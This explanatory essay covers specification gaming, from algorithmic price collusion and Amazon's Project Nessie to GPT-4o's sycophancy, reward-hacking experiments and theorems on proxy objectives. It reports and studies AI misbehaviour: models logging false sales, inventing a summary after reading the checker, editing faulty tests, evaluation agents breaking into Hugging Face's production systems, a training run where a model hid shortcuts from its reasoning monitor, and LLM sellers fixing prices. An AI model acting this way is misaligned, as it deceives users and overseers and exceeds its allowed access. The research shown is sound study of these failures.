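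The two papers also disagree about how close the programs came to their best strategies. The 2020 paper reported that both programs played a best response in about half of its simulations, and that programs in the rest lost very little by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation considered only a single price change, whereas theirs allowed a program to keep deviating. They also trained the programs differently, stopping every pair after two million periods. When they retrained five pairs under the 2020 paper's stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%, though five pairs is a small sample.

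If this account is right, the programs are partly succeeding and partly failing. They avoid the obvious price cut, which would lose money, but miss a more complex, profitable plan. Prices stay high because both programs miss it. More learning might lower prices, or it might lead to retaliation that no plan could beat.

Some recent work supports the 2020 reading. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) told Q-learning programs whether demand was high or low before they set a price. Economic theory predicts that patient colluders will charge more in a boom, while less patient ones must charge less, because undercutting is most tempting when there are many customers to win. The programs did both, depending on δ. When Ye removed their memory of past prices, the less patient programs went back to competitive prices, as they should if the threat of punishment had been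 holding prices up. But the patient ones could still charge more in booms, so punishment can't explain everything they did.

### A hundred years of practice

Even the programs that learn to collude do so slowly. With mid-range settings, the 2020 simulations took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be 97 years if sellers changed their prices every hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that Q-learning takes so long to find collusive strategies that they are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a dollar earned 100 periods from now is worth less than a cent today. They add that the simulations commit both sellers to the same program and start them at the same moment, which real competitors have no reason to arrange.

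Calvano and colleagues point out that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. But what a program learns with one partner is of little use with another. When Calvano and colleagues swapped the trained programs' partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off before swapping partners, so their index, which is based on prices instead of profits, could not recover after falling from 0.67 to 0.13.

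Frick tried a faster program that uses neural networks, so each result also informs its estimates for nearby prices. It reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, or six years of hourly pricing, but the average profit gain was only about 30%. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in just 36% of tests, though the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent. The unprofitable share was slightly higher, 41%, early in training, when prices were still close to competitive. A program can therefore pass the forced-cut test without charging high prices, so passing is evidence of collusion only when prices are also high.

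### Petrol stations in Germany

Simulations can't show what happens when real firms buy pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied the German petrol market, where a public database records every station's prices. Trade publications report that pricing software using artificial intelligence became widely available there in 2017, but nobody publishes a list of the stations that bought it.

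The researchers inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts happened within eight weeks. About 30% of stations met that test, mostly in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt algorithmic pricing may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for a decision at the brand's headquarters, since a brand may subsidise new software for all its stations, whoever manages them. They then compared margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale price.

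Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change. This suggests that the software wasn't raising margins merely by predicting demand better. In areas with two stations, the results depended on how many had adopted:

- If only one adopted, average margins didn't change compared with areas where neither had.
- If both adopted, margins rose by 2.2 cents a litre, or about 28%.

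The increase began about a year after both had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues argue that programs unable to compete would have raised margins at once, whereas programs learning to collude would need time. The delay is some evidence of collusion, but software that misjudges demand could also raise prices gradually as it gathers misleading data.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe a later version of the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Its test for adoption used reactions to the oil price and the weather instead of the size of price changes, and shortened the eight-week period to four. By this stricter test, about 20% of stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, yet the estimated effect was larger than before. Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all had adopted.

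Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, a station became more likely to respond at once to a rival's price cut with a cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to a rise. Quick matching of cuts makes undercutting less attractive, so this pattern fits collusion better than a simple failure to learn. The simulated programs, by contrast, also punished price rises.

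The researchers couldn't identify why margins rose, because they never saw the stations' software. They couldn't force a station to cut its price, or tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. A shared supplier might coordinate its customers' prices, as plaintiffs accuse the rental software company RealPage of doing, in which case the stations' own learning wouldn't explain the rise. German margins rose within a couple of years, and Q-learning as Calvano and colleagues simulated it is far too slow to explain that. The stations' software may learn faster, or it may raise prices in another way.

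### Programs compared with people

People also collude tacitly, so high prices set by software matter less if human sellers would have charged as much. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, compared pricing software with human sellers in the same simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one item from the cheapest seller if the price is no more than 4, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the customers equally. Supplying an item costs nothing. The competitive price is 1 and the monopoly price is 4.

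Werner recruited 313 people, some to set prices and others to receive the profits that the programs earned. Those who set prices played three repeated games, against other people, against trained Q-learning programs that had stopped learning, or against both. These are the average market prices across all three games:

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person and one program | 2.61 |
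| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people and one program | 1.32 |
| One person and two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

With two sellers, the programs set prices close to the monopoly price, and people's prices stayed lower throughout. Replacing one of two people with a program did not significantly change prices, which agrees with the German finding for areas where only one station had adopted algorithmic pricing. With three sellers, people's average price rose with practice, from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third, where it no longer differed significantly from the programs' price.

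The program that Werner chose to play against people used a strategy simple enough to check by hand. It charges 4 if every seller charged 4 in the last period or every seller charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. Two sellers who both charge 4 earn 120 each. If one cuts its price to 3, it takes all 60 customers and earns 180, but in the next period both charge 1 and earn 30 each. The seller that cut its price therefore makes 210 over the two periods instead of 240. If it cuts its price again every time the price recovers, it averages 105 a period, which is still less than 120.

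This program had therefore learned a punishment that works against repeated cheating as well as a single cut. Poor exploration is also an unlikely explanation, since with two sellers Werner's chosen settings kept about half of all choices random for nearly 70 million periods. But those settings came from a search for the most successful combination, and no shop could experiment on its customers for that long. Across all the settings Werner tried, about 9% of the strategies learned with two sellers didn't punish price cuts. Whether a Q-learning program colludes or fails to compete seems to depend on the market, the settings and how long it trains.

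### Language models as sellers

A shop could instead ask a language model to set its prices. The model would need no training in that particular market, so the objection about speed would not apply. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the first experiments on whether such sellers collude, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they wanted to know whether modern systems would collude without Q-learning's long training or its weakness against smarter competitors. According to Ye's summary, the models kept prices high together without being instructed to do so.

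Fish and colleagues also found that small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions could substantially change how high prices rose. The instructions are part of the specification. If two versions both ask for long-run profit but lead to different prices, the profit objective can't fully explain the difference. A firm could test this by changing one phrase at a time, much as Facebook tested the weight on angry reactions.

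Most of these experiments give every seller the same or a very similar model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that real competitors use different models, private instructions and different information, and update their prices at different times, any of which might disrupt collusion. Shops may soon provide better evidence. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint that Anthropic released in September 2026 for building shopping and merchant agents with its Claude models.

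Language models can also collude in the ordinary sense, by making an agreement. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs, models told to maximise their bank balance exchanged messages and agreed on prices. The agreement is in writing, so nobody needs to force a price cut to interpret the behaviour. The price-fixing was designed behaviour, because the instruction rewarded a larger balance however the model obtained it.

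### Amazon's Project Nessie

With the systems above, researchers have to work out whether high prices came from successful learning. In an antitrust suit filed in 2023, by contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon built a pricing program called Project Nessie to find products where other shops would follow a price rise, then raised those prices and kept them up after its rivals had followed. If so, the higher prices were the purpose of the program and not the result of a bug or a learning failure.

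Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop its automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. By this account, Nessie was a lower limit on prices, whereas the sellers of the $23.7 million book about flies had needed an upper one. Amazon also says that Nessie didn't work as intended and that it dropped the program years ago.

Nessie's launch metric would help to decide between the two accounts. It would support the FTC's if managers judged Nessie by the extra profit it made once rivals had raised their prices, and Amazon's if they judged it by how many products it stopped Amazon from selling at a loss. A trial could make such evidence public. Earlier reports said it would start in October 2026, and later ones say February 2027.

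## Making the same judgement about language models

Two specifications affect what a language model does. During training, its developer rewards some answers more than others, and the model learns to give the kinds of answers that score well. Afterwards, each user gives it a task with its own goal, such as reaching a sales quota or writing code that passes a set of tests. When the model does something nobody wanted, either specification may have rewarded it, so engineers have to find out which one to change.

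### Rewards in training and goals in the task

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text, train it to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals reflect such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

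Each signal has a weight, so the total reward resembles a feed's ranking formula. A platform runs its formula every time someone opens the app, so a new weight changes the feed at once. But a chatbot's rewards shape it during training, before anyone uses it, so changing a weight means training the model again.

Instructions can produce the same gaming as training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes an experiment with simulated users who ask a chatbot about a delusional idea, for example that the new streetlights are watching them. Each user's past conversations showed either scepticism about AI or complete trust in it. The researchers rewarded sensible answers to the sceptics and agreement with the trusting users. In one version, reinforcement learning changed the model's weights. In another, the weights stayed fixed while a second model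 repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions to raise the reward.

Both methods produced models that told trusting users what they wanted to hear. The rewritten instructions often stated the strategy in plain English, and deleting those lines reduced the gaming. The retrained model had no such lines, and its written reasoning rarely included the reason it agreed with some users and corrected others.

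### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a post on the company's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, one user complained that the model was calling people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

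The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has half the weight of the main one, the frank answer totals 1.05 and the flattering one 0.95. If the two signals have equal weight, the frank answer totals 1.3 and the flattering one 1.4. Training would then make flattery more common, even though the main signal still scores the frank answer higher by the same margin.

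Before OpenAI released the update, the model did well on the company's standard test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

The experiment could hardly have revealed the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training rewards. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well on those ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

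On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed OpenAI's longer account as reminiscent of a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug" (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's account mentions no faulty code, and as far as anyone can tell, the training program worked correctly and made highly rated answers more likely. Calling the incident a bug is still understandable, because the harm began with a release and stopped when OpenAI reversed it. The flattery doesn't fit the description of a learning failure either, since more data of the same kind would probably have produced a more skilful flatterer. The training objective rewarded the flattery, although OpenAI didn't intend it. OpenAI mostly promised to improve its tests and launch decisions, and it committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

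The Model Spec records what OpenAI wanted and explicitly discourages sycophancy, but it affects a model's training only as far as the reward signals enforce it. The rewards had come to favour something else, so the model could go against the Model Spec without departing from the objective it was trained on.

The diagnosis is still less certain than the one for Facebook's angry reaction. OpenAI wrote only a week after the release, and said that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI could test this by training the same update again without the thumbs signal and seeing how much of the flattery remained. The emergency change to the instructions was meant to limit the harm quickly, and it doesn't help identify the cause because instructions can suppress a habit that came from training.

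### False sales and a missing article

A flattering model flatters in every conversation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, by Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, Robert McCarthy and David Lindner, instead examines what models do when a particular task lets them get a high score they haven't earned. The researchers built eight such settings.

In one scenario, the model records a company's sales on the last day of the quarter. It reads emails and logs confirmed sales with a software tool, but the valid sales don't add up to its quota. It can reach the quota only by logging sales that don't count, such as a colleague's sale or one at too large a discount.

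In another, the model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own file, but the file for an article it should summarise is empty. The researchers tell the model that a program will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. The model games the task if it makes up an answer and doesn't report that anything is missing. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of the article.

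Every leading model the researchers tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find out whether training contributes, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. The second model in each pair was made by giving the first more reinforcement learning to reason through problems, mainly in mathematics and coding. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A model that had gamed 10% of its tasks would then game between about 13% and 27% of them. The 32% increase came from a pair whose first model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning, and the other three increases were at least 56%. On average, gaming quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

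Some of this may reflect ability, because the models without the extra training sometimes made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat. That fits the argument by Krakovna and colleagues that better algorithms find more loopholes. The extra training may also have rewarded similar tricks, which the models then repeated, or it may have taught the models a general style of reasoning in which they tend to notice how a task is scored. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations without access to the companies' training data.

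A model's developers can also look for causes in its training. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, says that cheating on tasks increased more than any other kind of misbehaviour during the later stages of training, and that Anthropic traced at least some of these effects to specific training data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a general method for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. If the method works on commercial models, engineers could find out whether the rewards caused a behaviour without retraining a model to test each possible cause.

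Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried changing the task instructions. When they told models to skip anything they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers to the missing task fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. When they forbade the specific trick in each setting, false sales fell almost to zero. Both changes helped less in the coding settings, where one of the tests demanded a wrong answer. The second also works only if the operator knows the trick beforehand, and operators of real systems often don't.

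### Newer models and faulty tests

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, on nine coding problems with faulty tests, which rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. Without any safeguard, the models gamed 23.6% of their attempts, either by writing the expected answers into their code or by editing the tests. This rate is not typical of leading models, because Gomez left out six others whose gaming rate in a first round fell below an 8% cut-off.

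Gomez then tried several safeguards, with 360 attempts for each:

| Safeguard | Attempts gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| One-line instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Tool for reporting faulty tests | 15.0% |
| Written policy against cheating | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool together | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped gaming altogether, and only Google's two Gemini models continued. The models solved about as many problems as before, so the drop in gaming didn't come from models giving up.

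The faulty test is a bug in the ordinary sense, and gaming almost disappeared when Gomez gave the models problems with correct tests. But the bug explains only why an honest solution fails, not why a model edits the test instead of reporting it. The drop to 5.3% shows that the same models can respond differently to the same bug. Engineers should fix the test, but they should also change what the model has been told or trained to do when it meets another faulty one.

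Gomez describes a much more serious example from an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents were given tasks that were impossible as configured. They looked for workarounds instead of reporting the faults, and eventually broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns, and proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying a broken task and stopping safely.

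### A penalty on the wrong text

Rewards can also contain bugs. In the Google blog post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

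Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a great improvement.

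Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer computed from the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout that run, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the faulty run. However, both runs were small-scale evidence about training methods, and the faulty run was not part of any production model, including Argon.

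The silence and the shortcuts have different causes. The silence was rewarded only because of a bug, since Google hadn't meant to penalise the reasoning. Some of the shortcuts evidently scored well under the rest of the reward, and would have done so even without the bug. Excluding the reasoning from the penalty should keep the model's account of what it does more honest, but to stop the shortcuts Google would have to change what the reward counts as a good solution.

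### Training models to sell, campaign and post

Approval was one signal among several in the GPT-4o case. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when winning over an audience is the whole objective. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini each chose the one they preferred. Training then reinforced the version most of them chose. In the method shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

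El and Zou measured success by how often the trained model beat its untrained version, where 50% would mean no improvement. They used another language model, GPT-4o, to check each message against the source material for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Wins after training | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
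| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception rose along with the gain in five of the six cases. The paper's summary makes the trade-off look worse because it reports relative increases and sometimes takes the gain and the harm from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama trained by a simpler method, under which deception rose by 5.7%. The deception figure comes from the method in the table and amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

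Llama's sales pitches must have become more persuasive mainly for reasons other than the few extra falsehoods. Even if each falsehood had turned a certain loss into a win, together they would have added only about 0.3 points to a gain of 5.9. Human participants also preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Qwen's social media posts are more worrying, because misleading ones nearly tripled while the model made the largest gain in the table. But Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competing for an audience doesn't always reward deception.

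El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, which put the two specifications in direct conflict. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't check them against the product description, so training didn't penalise false claims that sounded good. Giving the customers the description, or subtracting points for claims it doesn't support, would test whether this missing check led to the false claims.

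### Telling gaming from legitimate strategy

A good sales pitch and a misleading one both aim to win customers, so researchers need a rule for deciding which tactics count as gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues use the usual test, which is whether a tactic earns a high score in a way the model's developers or users didn't intend, but intention is hard to judge from a single action. In one of their settings, a customer service model must give every customer a link for rating it, but might omit the link by mistake. Since mistakes should affect angry and friendly customers equally, the researchers count only how much more often the model withholds the link from angry customers.

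Biddulph and Carroll use a stricter test, under which gaming must raise the model's reward and lower a "true reward" representing what the researchers want. This excludes clever tactics that raise both. But a true reward, like the hidden measure in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, is rarely available outside a laboratory. The same difficulty applies to language-model sellers that agree on prices, because whether a cartel counts as gaming or obedience depends on what the operator wants.

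Gomez avoids having to judge intention by listing two forbidden acts, hard-coding the expected answers and altering the tests, and by fixing the list before analysing any results. Software can detect an altered file with certainty, and the researcher can't widen the definition later to get a more striking number. The rule counts a model that alters a faulty test and also solves the problem correctly, though some programmers would call that a sensible repair. It doesn't count a model that recognises its solution is wrong but submits it because the tests accept it. To count those cases, Gomez would have had to establish what the model had recognised, and the Google run shows that written reasoning may not reveal this.

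Broader definitions of harm cover more behaviour but are easier to dispute. El and Zou count populist rhetoric as a harm, along with false claims, and by their measure populist rhetoric rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's campaign statements. Many voters would call such rhetoric ordinary campaigning. A false statement about a candidate's record is easier to classify, because anyone can check it against the biography the model received.

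These choices also make it hard to tell whether models are improving. Gomez's 23.6% covers two acts on nine faulty coding problems and leaves out the best-behaved models. The earlier rates cover eight settings and a wider range of tricks. To measure a trend, someone would have to run old and new models on the same tasks under the same definition.

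## Why measurable objectives drift away from human welfare

Companies usually have some reason to expect the number they maximise to rise with something people care about. For example, long comments between friends often mean a good conversation, and people often give a thumbs-up to a helpful answer. Theorists have worked out several ways that maximising such a number can still leave people worse off, even if the code is correct and the company means well. Each of these mathematical results depends on assumptions that fit some products better than others.

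### What the objective leaves out

An objective can include only what its designers have thought of and can measure. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. In one example, a recommender's designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being, which all compete for users' limited attention. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, ending below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers reward.

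An example with two attributes is enough to show why measurable objectives drift away from human welfare. Suppose a site divides 100 minutes of a user's attention between entertainment, *a*, and news, *b*, and the value to the user is √a + √b. The square roots represent diminishing returns, so the first ten minutes of either add more value than the last ten. The site's objective is √a, which leaves out the value of news.

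| Entertainment (a) | News (b) | Objective (√a) | Value (√a + √b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

As entertainment rises from 20 minutes to 50, the objective and the value to users both increase. From 50 minutes to 100, the objective rises by another 41% while the value to users falls to 10, well below its starting level. An engineer who checked the objective against users' welfare early on would have found that it tracked welfare.

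Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level, because the system can keep trading away whatever is left for something the objective rewards. They add that this isn't always bad. If the value were 2a + b, giving all 100 minutes to entertainment would be best for the user too. The harm arises when an attribute has diminishing returns, or when each further increase in it takes more resources than the last.

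Their main theorem is that the loss has no limit under such conditions, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the value stops falling at 10 because news can't go below zero minutes, but users' trust or mental health might have further to fall.

The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective. At 20 minutes of entertainment, an extra minute of it adds about twice as much value as an extra minute of news, so rewarding √a makes sense. At 50 minutes, an extra minute of either adds the same value, and the designer should stop or reward something else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a designer who keeps revising the objective like this can keep making gains, as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. In practice the designer has to notice when to switch, and the one number on the dashboard doesn't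 show this because it is still rising.

### Paying for one task of several

Economists have studied this problem in employee pay. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model to explain, among other things, why employers may pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output and employees respond strongly to incentives. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores has a reason to spend less time on whatever the tests don't measure. If those things matter enough, the school may do better with a flat salary. Measuring the scores more accurately wouldn't help, because the tests would still leave those things out.

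A recommender can't be trained on the equivalent of a flat salary, because if every ranking earned the same reward, it would have nothing to learn from. A teacher on a flat salary still has professional standards, colleagues and the law to go by. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares objectives to employment contracts, which also can't say what to do in every situation. Outside institutions and shared norms fill the gaps in contracts, and the paper proposes research on AI systems that could draw on these as people do.

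The comparison with employees has another limit. An employee may have interests that conflict with the employer's, but an AI system's only "values" are the objective that people programmed, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out. On that view, conflict with an AI system arises because nobody can write the objective completely and correctly.

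### How rare safe proxies are

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that few incomplete objectives are safe however hard a system pursues them. They call a proxy objective "unhackable" if switching from one policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) to another can never raise the proxy's expected score while lowering the expected true reward.

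In one example, a robot cleans some or all of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward for each room is how much the owner values having it clean.

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
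| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

When the rooms are equally valuable, leaving out one is safe here, but leaving out two isn't. Ignoring differences in value is safe until one room matters more than two others combined.

These results hold for a robot that always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can act at random, the first proxy in the table, which was safe, becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans just the attic averages 1 on both the proxy and the true rewards. One that cleans the attic and kitchen nine days in ten and does nothing on the tenth averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true rewards.

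Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable if the set of possible policies includes all the stochastic ones, which make some choices at random. A proxy is then unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. A constant proxy is like the recommender's flat salary, and a proxy that always ranks policies correctly leaves out nothing that matters to the ranking.

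The simplest version of the proof uses lotteries. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Under each reward, any other policy is then worth the same as some lottery between those two. Suppose one policy is worth the same as a 60% chance of the best policy, and otherwise the worst, under the true reward, but an 80% chance under the proxy. A lottery with a 70% chance of the best policy is then better than this policy under the true reward and worse under the proxy. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if each policy is worth the same lottery under both, in which case they rank all policies alike.

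Skalse and colleagues show that it doesn't help to consider only policies that already score well, even though training should discard the others. Limiting the system to policies that are nearly free of randomness doesn't help either, because both restrictions still leave room for small adjustments in every direction.

Limiting the system to a finite list of policies helps. For any such list whose policies don't all behave alike, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't copy the true ranking. A company choosing between ten finished versions of its feed has a finite list. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the company's launch metric is such a proxy, and adding an eleventh version could make a safe metric unsafe.

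Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. One wrongly ordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come across it. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would give no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is very unlikely to do that while learning to wash dishes. All but the most perfect proxies are hackable in theory, but in an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in only five of nine settings.

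### Proxies that fail under pressure

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a looser definition that is closer to how designers work. A designer usually has some existing behaviour in mind, such as ordinary traffic or the current feed, and picks a measure that is correlated with the true goal under that behaviour. The paper calls this behaviour the "base policy", and counts a measure as a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy, so a mediocre result that still improves on the base policy doesn't count.

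One test used a simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal was to keep everyone's commute short, and the proxy was average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting to join it didn't move. Human drivers rarely stop on a slip road indefinitely, so data on normal traffic would not have revealed the problem.

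The researchers also simulated a government setting lockdown rules, a device giving insulin to diabetic patients, and a chatbot trained on human preferences. These are the true rewards in each case, where higher is better:

| Setting | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Proxy with best penalty for straying | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
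| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Training on the proxy alone lowered the true reward every time. Adding a penalty for straying from the base policy raised it instead, though in the pandemic simulation the increase was less than half of what was possible. The penalised results somewhat overstate what a real designer could achieve, because the researchers chose the type and strength of penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't see. In the chatbot test, the researchers used a larger and more reliable scoring model as a substitute for the true reward. They didn't train a chatbot on it directly because, with enough training, a chatbot could game that model too.

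Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much protection a correlation gives:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The correlation under the base policy is r, and the gains are in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If a feed narrows evenly to a fraction *f* of what it used to show, χ² is 1/f − 1.

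Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and a new ranking raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If it did so by narrowing the feed to half of the old content, χ² is 1, and the true reward must have risen by at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If it narrowed the feed to a fifth, χ² is 4, and the formula gives (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = −0.25. The second feed may still be an improvement, but the correlation no longer guarantees it. To use the formula, a company has to know r, which it can't calculate without measuring what it really cares about at least some of the time.

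### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These are precise versions of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone uses them "for control purposes", as *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

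The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. A proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal also measures other things, so the highest scorers owe part of their score to those things. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal form, the relationship between proxy and goal changes once a system pushes the proxy beyond its usual range, as happened with average speed on the slip roads.

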